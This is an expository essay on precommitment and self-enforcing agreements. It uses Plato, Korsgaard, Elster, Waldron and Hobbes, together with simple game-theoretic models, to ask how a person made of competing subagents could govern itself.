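# Constitutional precommitment and self-enforcing institutions as models of how an agent made of parts could govern itself

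## The problem of governing an agent made of parts

Philosophers, economists and psychologists sometimes describe a single agent as a group of parts with different aims. On this view, a person's choices result from how the parts interact, much as a state's policies result from how its citizens and offices interact. The comparison between mind and state is nearly 2,400 years old, and it raises the question of what makes the parts of an agent keep an agreement they have made with one another.

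A *subagent* is a part of an agent that one can describe as having its own aims and some influence over what the whole does. A *composite agent* is one whose choices result from the interaction of several subagents. For example, a person might have three subagents: Work, Health and Family. They have to share the 60 hours a week left after sleep, meals and chores. Work stands for whatever in the person pulls toward the desk, Health for the pull toward exercise and rest, and Family for the pull toward home. "Work wants more hours" is shorthand for such a pull. Philosophers dispute how far parts like these are agents in their own right.

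The more usual picture gives the agent a *ruling goal*, one set of preferences that decides all its choices. Its standard mathematical form is the *expected-utility maximizer*, an agent that gives each outcome a number (its utility) and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average. Offered a sure 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing, it gambles, because the gamble averages 5. A person with a ruling goal could plan the week with a single formula, such as adding up the value of the hours at the desk, at the gym and at home, each with a fixed weight, so Work, Health and Family would have nothing left to negotiate.

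One reason to give up this model is inner conflict. People can feel drawn to a thing and held back from it at the same moment, and it is awkward to ascribe both feelings to something undivided. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives a more technical reason, using an example about pizza. An agent prefers pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best of all. Between pepperoni alone and mushrooms alone, it always keeps whichever it has. No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. If either topping had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if the two were equal, it would be willing to swap them freely in both directions. Yet nobody can exploit the agent by charging it for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because its preferences contain no cycle.

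A committee of two fits the case exactly if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and any change needs the consent of both. Wentworth shows more generally that, for any finite set of options, a committee that decides unanimously can represent any preferences without cycles, including preferences that depend on how the agent got where it is. The result leaves out uncertainty, and it shows only that a committee *could* produce the behaviour. It also takes the unanimity rule for granted. It doesn't explain why the mushroom member would wait for the other member's consent if it controlled the agent's hands when the waiter came round.

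### Agreements without a court

Work, Health and Family would all benefit from a settled division of the week, such as 36 hours for Work, 8 for Health and 16 for Family. Without one, each takes whatever time it can get, and the person ends up answering email at the dinner table and too tired to run. But the division has to hold even when one part would gain by breaking it. At six on Thursday, for example, the person is at the desk, the pull of Work is at its strongest, and Work would gain from another hour there.

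If one business partner breaks an agreement, the other can go to court. Within one person, any part that might punish a breach is either a party to the agreement or another part with its own aims. Outsiders can sometimes help, such as when a spouse calls or an employer locks the building at seven, but some part of the person has to want that help and arrange it.

In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An agreement is *self-enforcing* when, without an outside enforcer, each party that could break it does better by keeping it. We can see how this could happen with just Work and Family, leaving out Health. Every week, each chooses whether to keep to its own hours or grab some of the other's. If both keep to their own hours, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both grab,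 interruptions spoil most of the time and each gets 1.

Over a single week, the agreement collapses. Grabbing gives 5 instead of 3 if the partner keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner grabs, so both grab. This outcome is an equilibrium, although both would prefer the 3 they would each have received by keeping the agreement.

Now suppose the weeks go on without end, and both follow a simple rule: keep as long as nobody has ever grabbed, and after the first breach grab every week. Everything then turns on the *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later counts now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next week counts as 2.7 today. Keeping the agreement for good is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 5 this week and 1 in every later week, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good as breaking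 when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9 keeping is worth 30 and breaking 14. At δ = 0.4 keeping is worth 5 and breaking about 5.7, and the agreement fails.

The penalty in this example also needs no enforcer. Once both subagents grab every week, neither stops, because stopping alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Grabbing every week remains an equilibrium however patient the two are, though, so patience makes the agreement possible but does not guarantee it. The rule also works only if each side notices a breach. If Work could pass off an evening of email as relaxation, it would escape the penalty.

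### Plato's city and soul

The classic comparison of mind and state comes from Plato's *Republic*, written around 360 BCE. Plato wanted to know what justice is in a person, and looked first at a city, where he expected to see it on a larger scale. His city has three classes. Rulers deliberate for the good of the whole, auxiliaries fight and carry out the rulers' orders, and farmers, craftsmen and traders supply what everyone needs. The city is just when each class does only its own work.

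To show that a soul has the same structure, Plato starts from the principle that the same thing cannot act in contrary ways in the same part of itself, toward the same object, at the same time. A spinning top doesn't violate this principle when it moves and stands still at once, because its rim moves while its axis stays still. When a thirsty person refuses to drink, something in that person wants the drink and something else forbids it, so the soul has at least two parts, which Plato calls appetite and reason.

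He finds a third part, spirit, in the story of Leontius, who passed the corpses of executed men and longed to look at them. Leontius struggled with himself, gave in, and then cursed his own eyes. He was angry at his appetite, so the anger must come from another part. That part cannot be reason, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

These parts are close to what a modern writer would call subagents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, each has its own beliefs, emotions and desires. Reason pursues wisdom, spirit pursues honour, and appetite pursues bodily satisfaction and the money that buys it. The ruling part sets the whole person's aims. In someone ruled by spirit, even reason comes to think of the good as whatever is honourable.

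Plato describes disorder among the parts as a kind of civil war. He says that a city split between rich and poor is really two cities, and that the just man has bound his three parts together and become one instead of many. Zöller (2010), in *Autocracy. The Psycho-Politics of Self-Rule in Plato and Kant*, treats this as more than an illustration and suggests that political strife in the Greek cities may have produced the idea of a self with an inner constitution. As a later example of the comparison, Zöller quotes the eighteenth-century German aphorist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg on a man who called his higher and lower faculties the Upper House and the Lower House, and whose Upper House often passed bills that the Lower House rejected. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, points out that the English word "constitution" also has both senses, meaning either a political set-up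 or a person's bodily or mental health.

Plato relies on consent, force and, most of all, education to hold his arrangement together. The consent is temperance, which he defines as agreement among all the parts about which of them should rule. Reason and spirit supply the force by together standing guard over appetite, the largest part and the hardest to satisfy. Education fixes the right convictions in the soldiers as a dyer fixes purple in well-prepared wool, so that neither pleasure nor fear can wash them out. Plato thinks detailed legislation is nearly pointless, because well-brought-up citizens hardly need it, and reformers who try to stop fraud in a badly ordered city by passing laws are "cutting off the heads of a hydra."

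In the game above, Plato's approach amounts to changing the payoffs. He wants Work not to desire Family's evening, whereas a self-enforcing agreement would have to hold even if Work did. His remedy is good to the extent that the training succeeds. Where it fails, spirit can still restrain appetite, but hardly anything restrains reason. Plato restrains the city's rulers by more than upbringing, since he forbids them gold, silver and private property, but he describes no matching restraint on the ruling part of the soul. This is a reason to be careful with the analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars still disagree about whether city and person are alike enough to support all the conclusions he draws from the comparison.

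### Combat and constitution

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, found in these passages an alternative to what she calls the *combat model*, the most familiar account of inner conflict. In that model, reason and passion are "independent sources of motivation struggling for control," and the person does whatever the stronger one dictates.

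She thinks this makes little sense. If an action is just the outcome of a fight between forces inside someone, it is hard to say how it differs from a blush or a muscle spasm. Adding a person who stands above the fight and picks a side would not help, because this person would be identical with neither reason nor passion and so would have no basis for choosing.

In the *constitutional model*, the parts hold offices. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. A city acts in the same three steps when its people ask for roads, its rulers say yes or no, and its officials build them. The model also explains when an act belongs to the whole rather than to one part. Korsgaard observes that when a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker was a soldier under the rulers' orders. Likewise, if the desire to work simply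 overpowers the desire to go home on Thursday evening, staying late is something that happened in the person rather than something the person did. If the person has a settled way of deciding such things, and it gives the evening to Work, staying late is the act of the whole person, including Family.

Markus Schlosser's *Review of Self-Constitution* explains that Korsgaard identifies the self with the principles that bind the parts into one agent, not with a heap of impulses or an extra thing behind them. Schlosser is unconvinced by her case against the rival view, which follows David Hume in tracing action to the passions. He argues that a follower of Hume can accept that a mind is an organized system and still hold that actions are the effects of forces within it. Insisting that such an agent would be a mere spectator assumes the point at issue. This dispute matters less for the question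 of government than it might seem, because states have offices even though their laws operate only through the motives of actual people.

The harder question is why a part should respect its office. Korsgaard asks a similar question about political procedures. An acquittal stands even if new evidence later shows that the jury was wrong, so the procedure's authority cannot come from the quality of each result. It also cannot come just from the results usually being good, because that would give no reason to follow the procedure when one knows the result will be bad. She answers that people need some such procedures, and have to stand by the outcomes, to act together at all.

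That is a reason for the whole, but less clearly one for Family, which loses the evening and may have no stake in whether the person counts as a unified agent. An argument from the first book of *The Republic*, which Korsgaard retells, is closer to what a self-enforcing agreement needs. A gang of thieves who cheat one another cannot pull off a robbery, so each thief has his own stake in the gang's good order. But a thief who plans to leave town after the next job has little to lose by cheating, like a subagent with a low discount factor.

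### A constitution without a ruler

In Plato's constitution, reason is "the one ruling principle," and the other parts are its subjects. This doesn't imply that every agent with a constitution must have a part, or a goal, in charge of the rest.

Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) allows for this difference. She argues that a person should follow reason because the person's constitution gives reason the job of ruling, and the person is to be identified with the constitution as a whole. She then turns to Immanuel Kant, who calls a government despotic when whoever holds supreme authority, whether a king or a majority, carries out all the functions of government directly. In a republic, a constitution divides those functions among separate officials, and no one in particular has to hold supreme authority.

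Korsgaard shows why that matters with the example of a hundred people who want to form a state. Ninety-eight favour majority rule and two favour the rule of one man, Solomon. The ninety-eight cannot settle the dispute by pointing to their majority, because the hundred disagree about whether a majority should decide. A republic avoids this problem because its people are united "not under a centralized authority, but under constitutional forms themselves." She concludes that if the analogy with the soul holds, Kant must also reject the despotism of reason.

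A constitution can assign offices to the subagents with or without making one of them the ruler. In the running example, it might let Work set the timetable after hearing from the other two, which would make Work the ruler. It might instead give each subagent its own hours and require all three to consent to any change, so that none of them rules.

Is an agent without a ruler defective? Korsgaard holds that a good constitution unifies the agent and that a bad one undercuts agency. Her example of disunity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes out for air, heads for a book in a shop window, follows a friend into a bar before reaching the shop, and goes home with a headache, having accomplished nothing. Michael Garnett, in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, replies that she conflates different kinds of unity. When Canada's foreign minister makes a demand of Iran, Canada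 has made it, whereas a Canadian pundit's demand is only the pundit's own. Any constitution that settles who speaks for the whole provides that kind of unity. Republics also deliberately separate their powers, which is a kind of disunity, but no one thinks them defective for it. And circumstances could spoil a well-ordered person's evening in the same way as Jeremy's.

Garnett's distinction seems right, and it is compatible with the idea that an agent can be divided and still function. Chappell goes a little further and holds, like the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams, that values do conflict and that it is sometimes rational to be conflicted. A person with a demanding job and a sick child may be in that position every day, and still needs some way to decide whether to stay at work or go home.

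### What political theory offers

Political thinkers have proposed several devices for keeping agreements where no higher court exists, and each has a rough counterpart inside a person. Jon Elster studied *precommitment*, acting now to remove or penalize an option one expects to be tempted by later, as when the person leaves the laptop at the office on Friday. Thomas Hobbes wanted a *sovereign*, one person or assembly that enforces all agreements but is bound by none. Roger Myerson explained why a ruler can gain by being answerable to supporters, who otherwise have little reason to trust the ruler's promises. Barry Weingast examined how the governed can enforce a limit themselves once they share a *focal point*, a solution each party chooses because it expects the others to choose it.

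Other devices divide the power to decide. The *separation of powers* gives different bodies different powers, so that none controls every decision. A *veto* lets one party block a change, which would allow Health to stop any plan that cut into sleep. Majority voting would let any two of the three subagents outvote the third, but it risks a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Procedures can stop the cycling by limiting which proposals come up and in what order, though this gives influence to whoever controls the agenda. The rules for changing the rules determine how long any of these arrangements lasts. The subagents could also give up on governing themselves and merge into a single ruling goal. Richard Ngo's "coalitional agency" is one proposed alternative to such a merger.

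## Elster on self-binding, in persons and in constitutions

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used a story from Homer's *Odyssey* as his model of precommitment. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them beforehand to ignore any order to untie him. Someone who leaves their laptop at the office on Friday so they can't work over the weekend is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. Elster suggested that some political institutions also work this way, but he took back most of that suggestion in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000).

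Ulysses interested Elster because he is only partly rational. He would give in to the Sirens' song, but he foresees this and has himself tied to the mast. In the 1979 book, Elster set several conditions for self-binding. The person must act at one time in order to make a certain choice more likely later, so a smoker who throws out her cigarettes to avoid smoking has bound herself, but one who forgets them at home has not. Binding must be easier than resisting the temptation. The act must also set off a causal process in the outside world, which excludes mere resolutions because they rely on the same will that the person expects to fail.

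### Reasons and devices

Most people prefer more options to fewer, so they need a special reason to bind themselves. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's later book, gives passion, change of preferences and two kinds of time-inconsistency as reasons. A plan is time-inconsistent if the agent will have no incentive to carry it out when the time comes.

"Passion" here covers drunkenness and drug craving as well as anger and fear. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an article on precommitment and constitutions, Elster describes several ways passion upsets a plan. A man who meant to take a taxi home may persuade himself, after some drinks, that he is fit to drive. Someone who had resolved to stay calm may lose his temper without a thought for the consequences. A person may accept a cigarette even though he knows he shouldn't. These differences matter when choosing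 a remedy, because a penalty deters only people who are still able to notice it.

Two stories about cocaine show the contrast. The economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver clinic that offered to blackmail its patients. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use, leave it with the clinic and agree to random tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. One doctor addressed his to the state medical board and asked it to revoke his licence. This works if the patient can still fear for his career when tempted. Jeannette, a single mother who worked as a cashier, could not count on such fear when a boyfriend invited her to a crack party on payday. She gave a friend the money she needed for the next week's food and rent, and told the friend not to return it before Monday, however much she begged.

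Unlike a passion, a change of preferences lasts. Elster cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who means to give his estates to the peasants once he inherits them, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her never to consent, whatever he may say when he is older.

Other people's expectations can also make a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a firm promises that if it has to lay off workers, the newest will go first. Workers who believed this would stay longer, and the firm would benefit from lower turnover. But workers know that in a bad year the firm will want to dismiss its least productive workers instead, so they don't believe the promise. Elster's solution is for the firm to accept a union, which will enforce the promise. However, the union will also pursue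 its own aims, such as higher wages.

Jeannette bound herself by removing an option, and the clinic's patients did so by adding a penalty. A third device is delay. Christmas clubs, once a popular way of saving in America, took weekly deposits at little or no interest and let nobody withdraw money before late November. Customers wanted this restriction. People can also bind themselves by avoiding knowledge. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had been hostile or neutral, and burned them so that he would have no reason to be angry.

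The same thing can be a reason for self-binding in one case and a device for it in another. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, gives the example of anger. People bind themselves against it, but they also commit themselves to it when they want to get their way. In 1979 he thought that removing options was usually impossible or too burdensome, and that most people did better by increasing the penalty for a lapse and working on their desires. For example, a smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does.

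### A preference that reverses

Time-inconsistency can arise without passion or a second party. Suppose an agent counts everything later than now at half its value, and must choose between a reward of 6 at time 1 and a reward of 10 at time 2. At time 0 both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5, and the agent prefers to wait. At time 1 the smaller reward is available immediately and worth its full 6, while the larger is still worth 5, so the agent takes the smaller one.

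In the meantime, the agent has learned nothing new about the rewards, and no craving has overcome it. At time 0 it would have given up as much as 2, the difference between 5 and 3, for a device that held it to the larger reward, provided it foresaw the reversal. An agent that confidently expects to wait will give up nothing for the device and then take the 6 anyway.

The discount factor δ from the game between Work and Family does not produce this reversal. The agent compares 6δ with 10δ² at time 0, and 6 with 10δ at time 1. The first pair is the second multiplied by δ, so the agent ranks the rewards the same way both times. Elster therefore sides with the psychologists who think that people discount hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward *t* periods away by 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a positive constant. With *k* = 1, the two rewards are worth 3 and about 3.3 at time 0, and 6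 and 5 at time 1, so the agent prefers the larger reward at time 0 and the smaller one at time 1.

The curves showing the values of the two rewards cross as the smaller reward comes near. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* cites psychological research that finds many such cases in humans and other animals. Its example is a person who always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence. Elster considers failures to give up smoking weak evidence for this explanation, because craving or wishful thinking may cause them instead. He finds failures to save, exercise or go to bed early more telling, since no strong impulse stands in the way.

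### Commitment devices in the field

If some people foresee their own reversals, they should accept a device that does nothing but restrict them. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank, then offered 710 of them, picked at random, an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount that the customer had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 people, or 28 percent, opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to sign up, as one would expect if some of them knew their own weakness.

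Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman instead raised the price of a lapse, in an experiment they described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered Filipino smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test. Smokers who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 percent accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in the control group, and a difference remained in a surprise test after a year. Three points is a small effect, but if the offer did nothing for the people who declined it, roughly a quarter of those who accepted passed because of it.

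So commitment devices can work, but most people refuse them. Perhaps they see no need, or want to keep the money free for emergencies; we can't tell which from the take-up figures alone. In both experiments, the customers relied on a bank that would follow their earlier instructions and had no stake in whether they smoked or shopped.

### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose research on discounting Elster uses, thinks people can often manage without a bank. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he describes *personal rules*, such as never drinking alone or always leaving the office at six. Nobody else enforces them. They work because the person treats each choice as a precedent. Someone who breaks the rule tonight has reason to expect to break it tomorrow too, and so risks losing the benefit of keeping it on all the evenings that follow.

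Suppose the agent in the earlier example is at time 1, facing 6 now or 10 a period later, and knows that the same kind of choice will come up once more. If it considers only today's choice, it gives in, because it values the later 10 at only 5 today. The next choice is still in the future, so the agent now values giving in then at 3 and waiting then at 5. If it believes it will do next time whatever it does now, it compares 6 + 3 = 9 with 5 + 5 = 10, and waits. In general, waiting gives up 1 today and protects 2 for each later choice that depends on it. With just one later choice, the rule holds if the agent thinks that a lapse now would raise the chance of a lapse then by at least one half.

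This resembles the weekly game in which a single grab by Work or Family ended their cooperation, except that the parties are now one person at different times. The same two patterns are stable. An agent that trusts itself has a reason to hold out today, because giving in would end the series. If it expects to give in tomorrow whatever it does today, it has no series to protect, so it takes the 6 and confirms its distrust of itself.

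One objection to this reasoning is that tonight's drink may be only a sign that someone is the sort of person who will drink tomorrow. Refusing it to avoid the bad sign then seems like cooling the thermometer to bring down a fever. But I think a lapse also does damage of its own, by weakening the confidence that the next refusal depends on.

Ainslie worries more about loopholes. A birthday or a bad day at work can seem like an exception that sets no precedent, so many people find it easier to give up drinking than to drink in moderation. People who guard too anxiously against loopholes can become rigid and keep a rule long after it has stopped helping them.

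Elster discussed manoeuvres of this kind in 1979, calling them private side bets, and refused to count them as precommitment because they change nothing in the outside world. For the same reason, they are attractive to an agent that has to govern itself without outside help. But they work only on a party that wants the later rewards. At six on Thursday, Work may care nothing about the dinners that a bad precedent would spoil, and then its only reason to stop is the prospect of Family's retaliation.

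### Constitutions as self-binding

The comparison between Ulysses and a state is much older than Elster. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who observed in the seventeenth century that kings usually instruct their judges to uphold the law even against the king's own commands. Spinoza held that a minister who refuses an unlawful order is still obeying the king, because the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees. In 1979 Elster extended the idea to democracies, suggesting that voters use periodic elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness, since representatives they could recall at any moment would keep reversing their policies. He gave independent central banks as another example.

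In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political and legal theorist Stephen Holmes defends constitutions that bind people, even when those people never agreed to them and a minority can block changes. He begins with Rousseau's objection that it is absurd for the will to bind itself for the future. Thomas Jefferson similarly held that the dead have no rights over the earth, and wanted constitutions to expire with the generation that made them. According to Kis's summary in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's main point is that individuals cannot act together until they have settled on a way of deciding, and they can't decide anything else while that is constantly in dispute. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders enable later generations to act. Holmes compares constitutional rules to rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also make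 it possible for them to say something.

The best-known reply is by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and his book *Law and Disagreement*. He thinks Holmes is describing something other than precommitment. Ulysses rules out one particular act, whereas people who adopt a procedure accept whatever decision it produces. Constitutions that protect basic rights do rule out particular decisions, but Waldron sees two further differences between them and Ulysses' case.

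Ulysses is lucid when he orders his crew to bind him and bewitched when he tries to cancel the order, so it is clear which of his wishes deserves respect. A parliament that disagrees with the framers of a constitution may be lucid too. Citizens disagree about rights in good faith, and the only thing that changes from one generation to the next may be how many people hold each view. A delay would guard against a passing panic while leaving the decision with the majority.

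Waldron also argues that judges, unlike Ulysses' crew, do not carry out a precise instruction. They must use their own judgment to apply abstract principles to cases the framers never imagined. He makes a similar point about a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. Whether the drinker gets the keys back at midnight depends on what the friend decides then, which the drinker cannot fully control in advance.

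Kis accepts both differences but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that perfectly lucid people who know that one procedure tends to produce better decisions than another have a reason to commit themselves to it, even though it will block some decisions that the other would have allowed. He adds that Waldron's argument, if it worked, would also count against elected parliaments, because representatives too are a small group who often disagree with the voters and use their own judgment. Rousseau concluded that a people with a parliament does not govern itself, but Waldron wants to defend parliaments.

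The reply refutes the idea that self-binding requires a fit of madness. It doesn't settle who decides which procedure is better, and the people who will have to live under it may disagree about that too. Work and Health may likewise disagree about how much sleep the person needs, even if neither is irrational.

### Elster's retraction

By 2000 Elster had come to criticize his earlier view. He credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics try to bind only others and "never try to bind themselves." Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He also points out that Ulysses bound others as well as himself, since he put wax in the rowers' ears.

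The French constitution of 1791, for example, forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them or allowed it. In 1789 Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and had later ordered a regiment to march on Paris. The assembly won that struggle and remembered it when writing the constitution. The king had no say in the rule. As Elster notes, the constitution gave him a veto, but he could not veto the constitution itself.

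Majorities can use a constitution to bind minorities. Suppose that 51 percent of a constituent assembly favour strong property rights and fear that public opinion is turning against those rights. They can write the rights into the constitution by simple majority and require a 67 percent vote to remove them. The majority has then given up nothing it wanted and has made it harder for its opponents to win later, although the limit on future legislatures looks like self-restraint.

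Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes constitutional rules that restrict the government's own conduct from those that restrict only other people's. A government that writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution commits itself to keeping the ban, but the ban restricts only shopkeepers. If it writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms, it also restricts its own conduct, because it would otherwise pay those subsidies.

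Elster's deeper objection is that a society has no self of the right kind. He grants that an individual is divided, but thinks one part is in charge and can plan to restrain the impulsive parts. In a society, no group has a natural claim to represent the general interest against the others. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," he writes. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* goes further and calls the comparison with Ulysses abortive. Ulysses already had a will when he gave his orders, but a people needs a rule for forming a collective will before it can bind that will.

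A person who inherits a fortune can keep himself from spending it by buying a certificate that he cannot cash for a year. But according to Elster, a society has nothing outside itself to bind it, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even those can only make a breach less attractive. If enough people with enough power ignore the constitution, it stops working. Binding a society too tightly may even provoke a breach. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought the French should be treated like lunatics whom one avoids tying up because the ropes might enrage them.

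Elster did not entirely give up the idea of constitutional self-binding. He still regards the Hungarian constitution-makers of 1989–90 as having bound themselves, because they deliberately created a court with the power to strike down parliament's laws. But he no longer infers that a rule was adopted to restrain people from the fact that it does so. Periodic elections may restrain impulsive voters, but no electorate ever introduced them for that reason. The representatives' own motives more likely explain why voters cannot dismiss them at will.

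Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the more credible a commitment is, the harder it is to make, because the obstacles that would prevent its repeal also tend to hinder its adoption. Commitments that are easier to make are weaker. In 1985, for example, the United States Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991. The law exempted some large programmes from the automatic cuts, and Congress later changed the schedule. The deficit in 1991 was 265 billion dollars.

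### Which Ulysses to obey

Pelc's *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Oxford in November 2025, opens by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They receive two contradictory orders from the same captain, and normally a later order cancels an earlier one. According to the University of Oxford's *The Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture by Krzysztof Pelc*, the lecture also covered governments that give in to temptation, such as by printing money before an election, and asked when constraints keep people disciplined and when they become oppressive.

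In Homer's story, the crew have good grounds for following Ulysses's first order over his second. The first order mentions the second and tells them to disregard it. The goddess Circe has warned Ulysses about the song, so the first order is not a whim. The danger also has a definite end, after which, in Spinoza's telling, Ulysses thanks them. He supports the first order before and after the song, and opposes it only while he hears the song. Jeannette's friend is in a similar position, because she can expect Jeannette to be sober on Monday.

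The Russian nobleman's wife has much less help. Her husband's new opinions may last for the rest of his life, and he may have good reasons for them. If she holds him to his promise, he may never thank her. Even if he did, his gratitude would not prove much. Elster remarked in 1979, when discussing how children are raised, that almost any scheme of education could produce adults who approve of it.

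In his article on constitutions, Elster leaves out the nobleman because he thinks lasting changes of preference have no counterpart in constitutional precommitment. But his own example of the 51 percent who entrench property rights suggests otherwise, since they fear such a change and, like the nobleman, take the decision out of their successors' hands.

Suppose that a mind has no part in charge. Work, Health and Family then relate to one another as groups in a society do, and none has a natural claim to speak for the whole person. Elster's reasons for doubting that societies bind themselves also apply to such a person. Suppose that in January, Work and Family want a higher income and get the person to sign a two-year contract with long hours and a heavy penalty for leaving. Health never agreed to it. By June, a back injury has given Health more influence, and Family, tired of empty evenings,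 has changed sides. The two would now cut the hours, but the penalty stops them. The person may call this sticking to a plan, but it is equally accurate to say that an earlier coalition is binding a later one, and that only Work, which gave up nothing, still benefits.

The case would be different if all three had accepted the contract in January because each expected to be tempted to break it. Each would then have given something up to hold itself to a plan it wanted. The two cases look alike from the outside, since the person signs the same paper in both, but they differ in who consented and whose later choices the contract restricts.

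Ulysses also had a mast, a rope and a crew. People can often get the equivalent from a bank or a friend, but an agent without outside help has to find it among its own parts. Like Ulysses's rope, something must prevent or deter the act. The agent also needs parts that can serve as the crew, which means the temptation does not affect them and they have some power over what the agent does. The part concerned with health might serve on Thursday evening, since unanswered email has no pull on it, but only if it can get the person out of the chair.

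The crew must also have a reason to keep their captain tied up and a reason to release him afterwards. Homer's sailors had the first, because they would have died on the rocks along with him. As for the second, Sánchez-Cuenca points out that giving an enforcer more independence makes a commitment more credible, but also makes it easier for the enforcer to use that power against whoever granted it. The crew could have left their captain tied to the mast and taken the ship. Hobbes accepted a similar risk with his sovereign because he thought the alternative was worse.

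## Hobbes's case for a single enforcer

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war in England. He argued that people who want peace must hand all their power to a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly. If the same argument holds for a mind whose parts are Work, Health and Family, those parts cannot govern themselves by agreement alone and need one part that rules the others.

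### Why promises fail without a common power

Hobbes begins his case in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery", with the rough equality of human beings. Some are stronger than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. So strength alone makes nobody safe, and everyone has about the same hope of getting what he wants. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to band together and take it.

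In these conditions, it is reasonable even for people who aren't greedy to strike first. Some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, so those who would be content with a modest holding must seize more power than they want, because they could not survive for long on defence alone. Hobbes calls the situation war even on days without fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days and not one or two showers. To readers who think this too gloomy, he points out that they lock their chests against their own servants and children, even in a country that has laws and officers to enforce them.

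In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that people can't escape the state of nature just by promising to leave one another alone. In a covenant, someone has to trust another to perform later. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy." Some people are too proud to break their word, but Hobbes thinks they are too rare to rely on, so he relies on fear to make people keep their promises.

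The game between Work and Family shows the problem. Suppose Work asks Family to give up this Saturday so that Work can finish a project, and promises to give up the next one in return. With the same payoffs as before, once Family has given up its Saturday, Work gets 3 if it keeps its promise and 5 if it breaks it, so it breaks it. Family foresees this and refuses to go first, so both end up with 1.

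Now add an enforcer that fines every breach 3 points and fines nothing else.

| Payoff to Work | Family keeps | Family breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Work keeps | 3 | 0 |
| Work breaks, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Work breaks, fine of 3 | 2 | −2 |

With the fine, Work does better by keeping the deal whatever Family does, so Family can safely go first. Any fine above 2 has this effect if it is always imposed, because a side that breaks the deal gains 2 when its partner keeps it and 1 when its partner breaks it. A fine of 1.5 is too small because breaking the deal would still be worth 3.5 when the partner keeps it, so each side would want to be the only one to cheat. A fine of 3 that the enforcer imposes only half the time has the same problem, because it averages 1.5.

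When Work and Family policed each other, their agreement held only if both cared enough about later weeks. If the fine is large and certain enough, it deters even a party that cares only about today, so nobody has to pay it.

### The covenant that creates a sovereign

In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes considers some arrangements weaker than a single enforcer. A small league gives no protection, because a few extra men on the other side can defeat it. Members of a large crowd who each follow their own judgment get in one another's way. A common commander for a single war isn't enough, because the allies will fight one another once they have no common enemy. Hobbes thinks bees and ants can live together without a government because their private good is the same as the common good, and none of them believes it could run things better than the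 others. By that standard, a mind whose parts all wanted the same things would need no sovereign.

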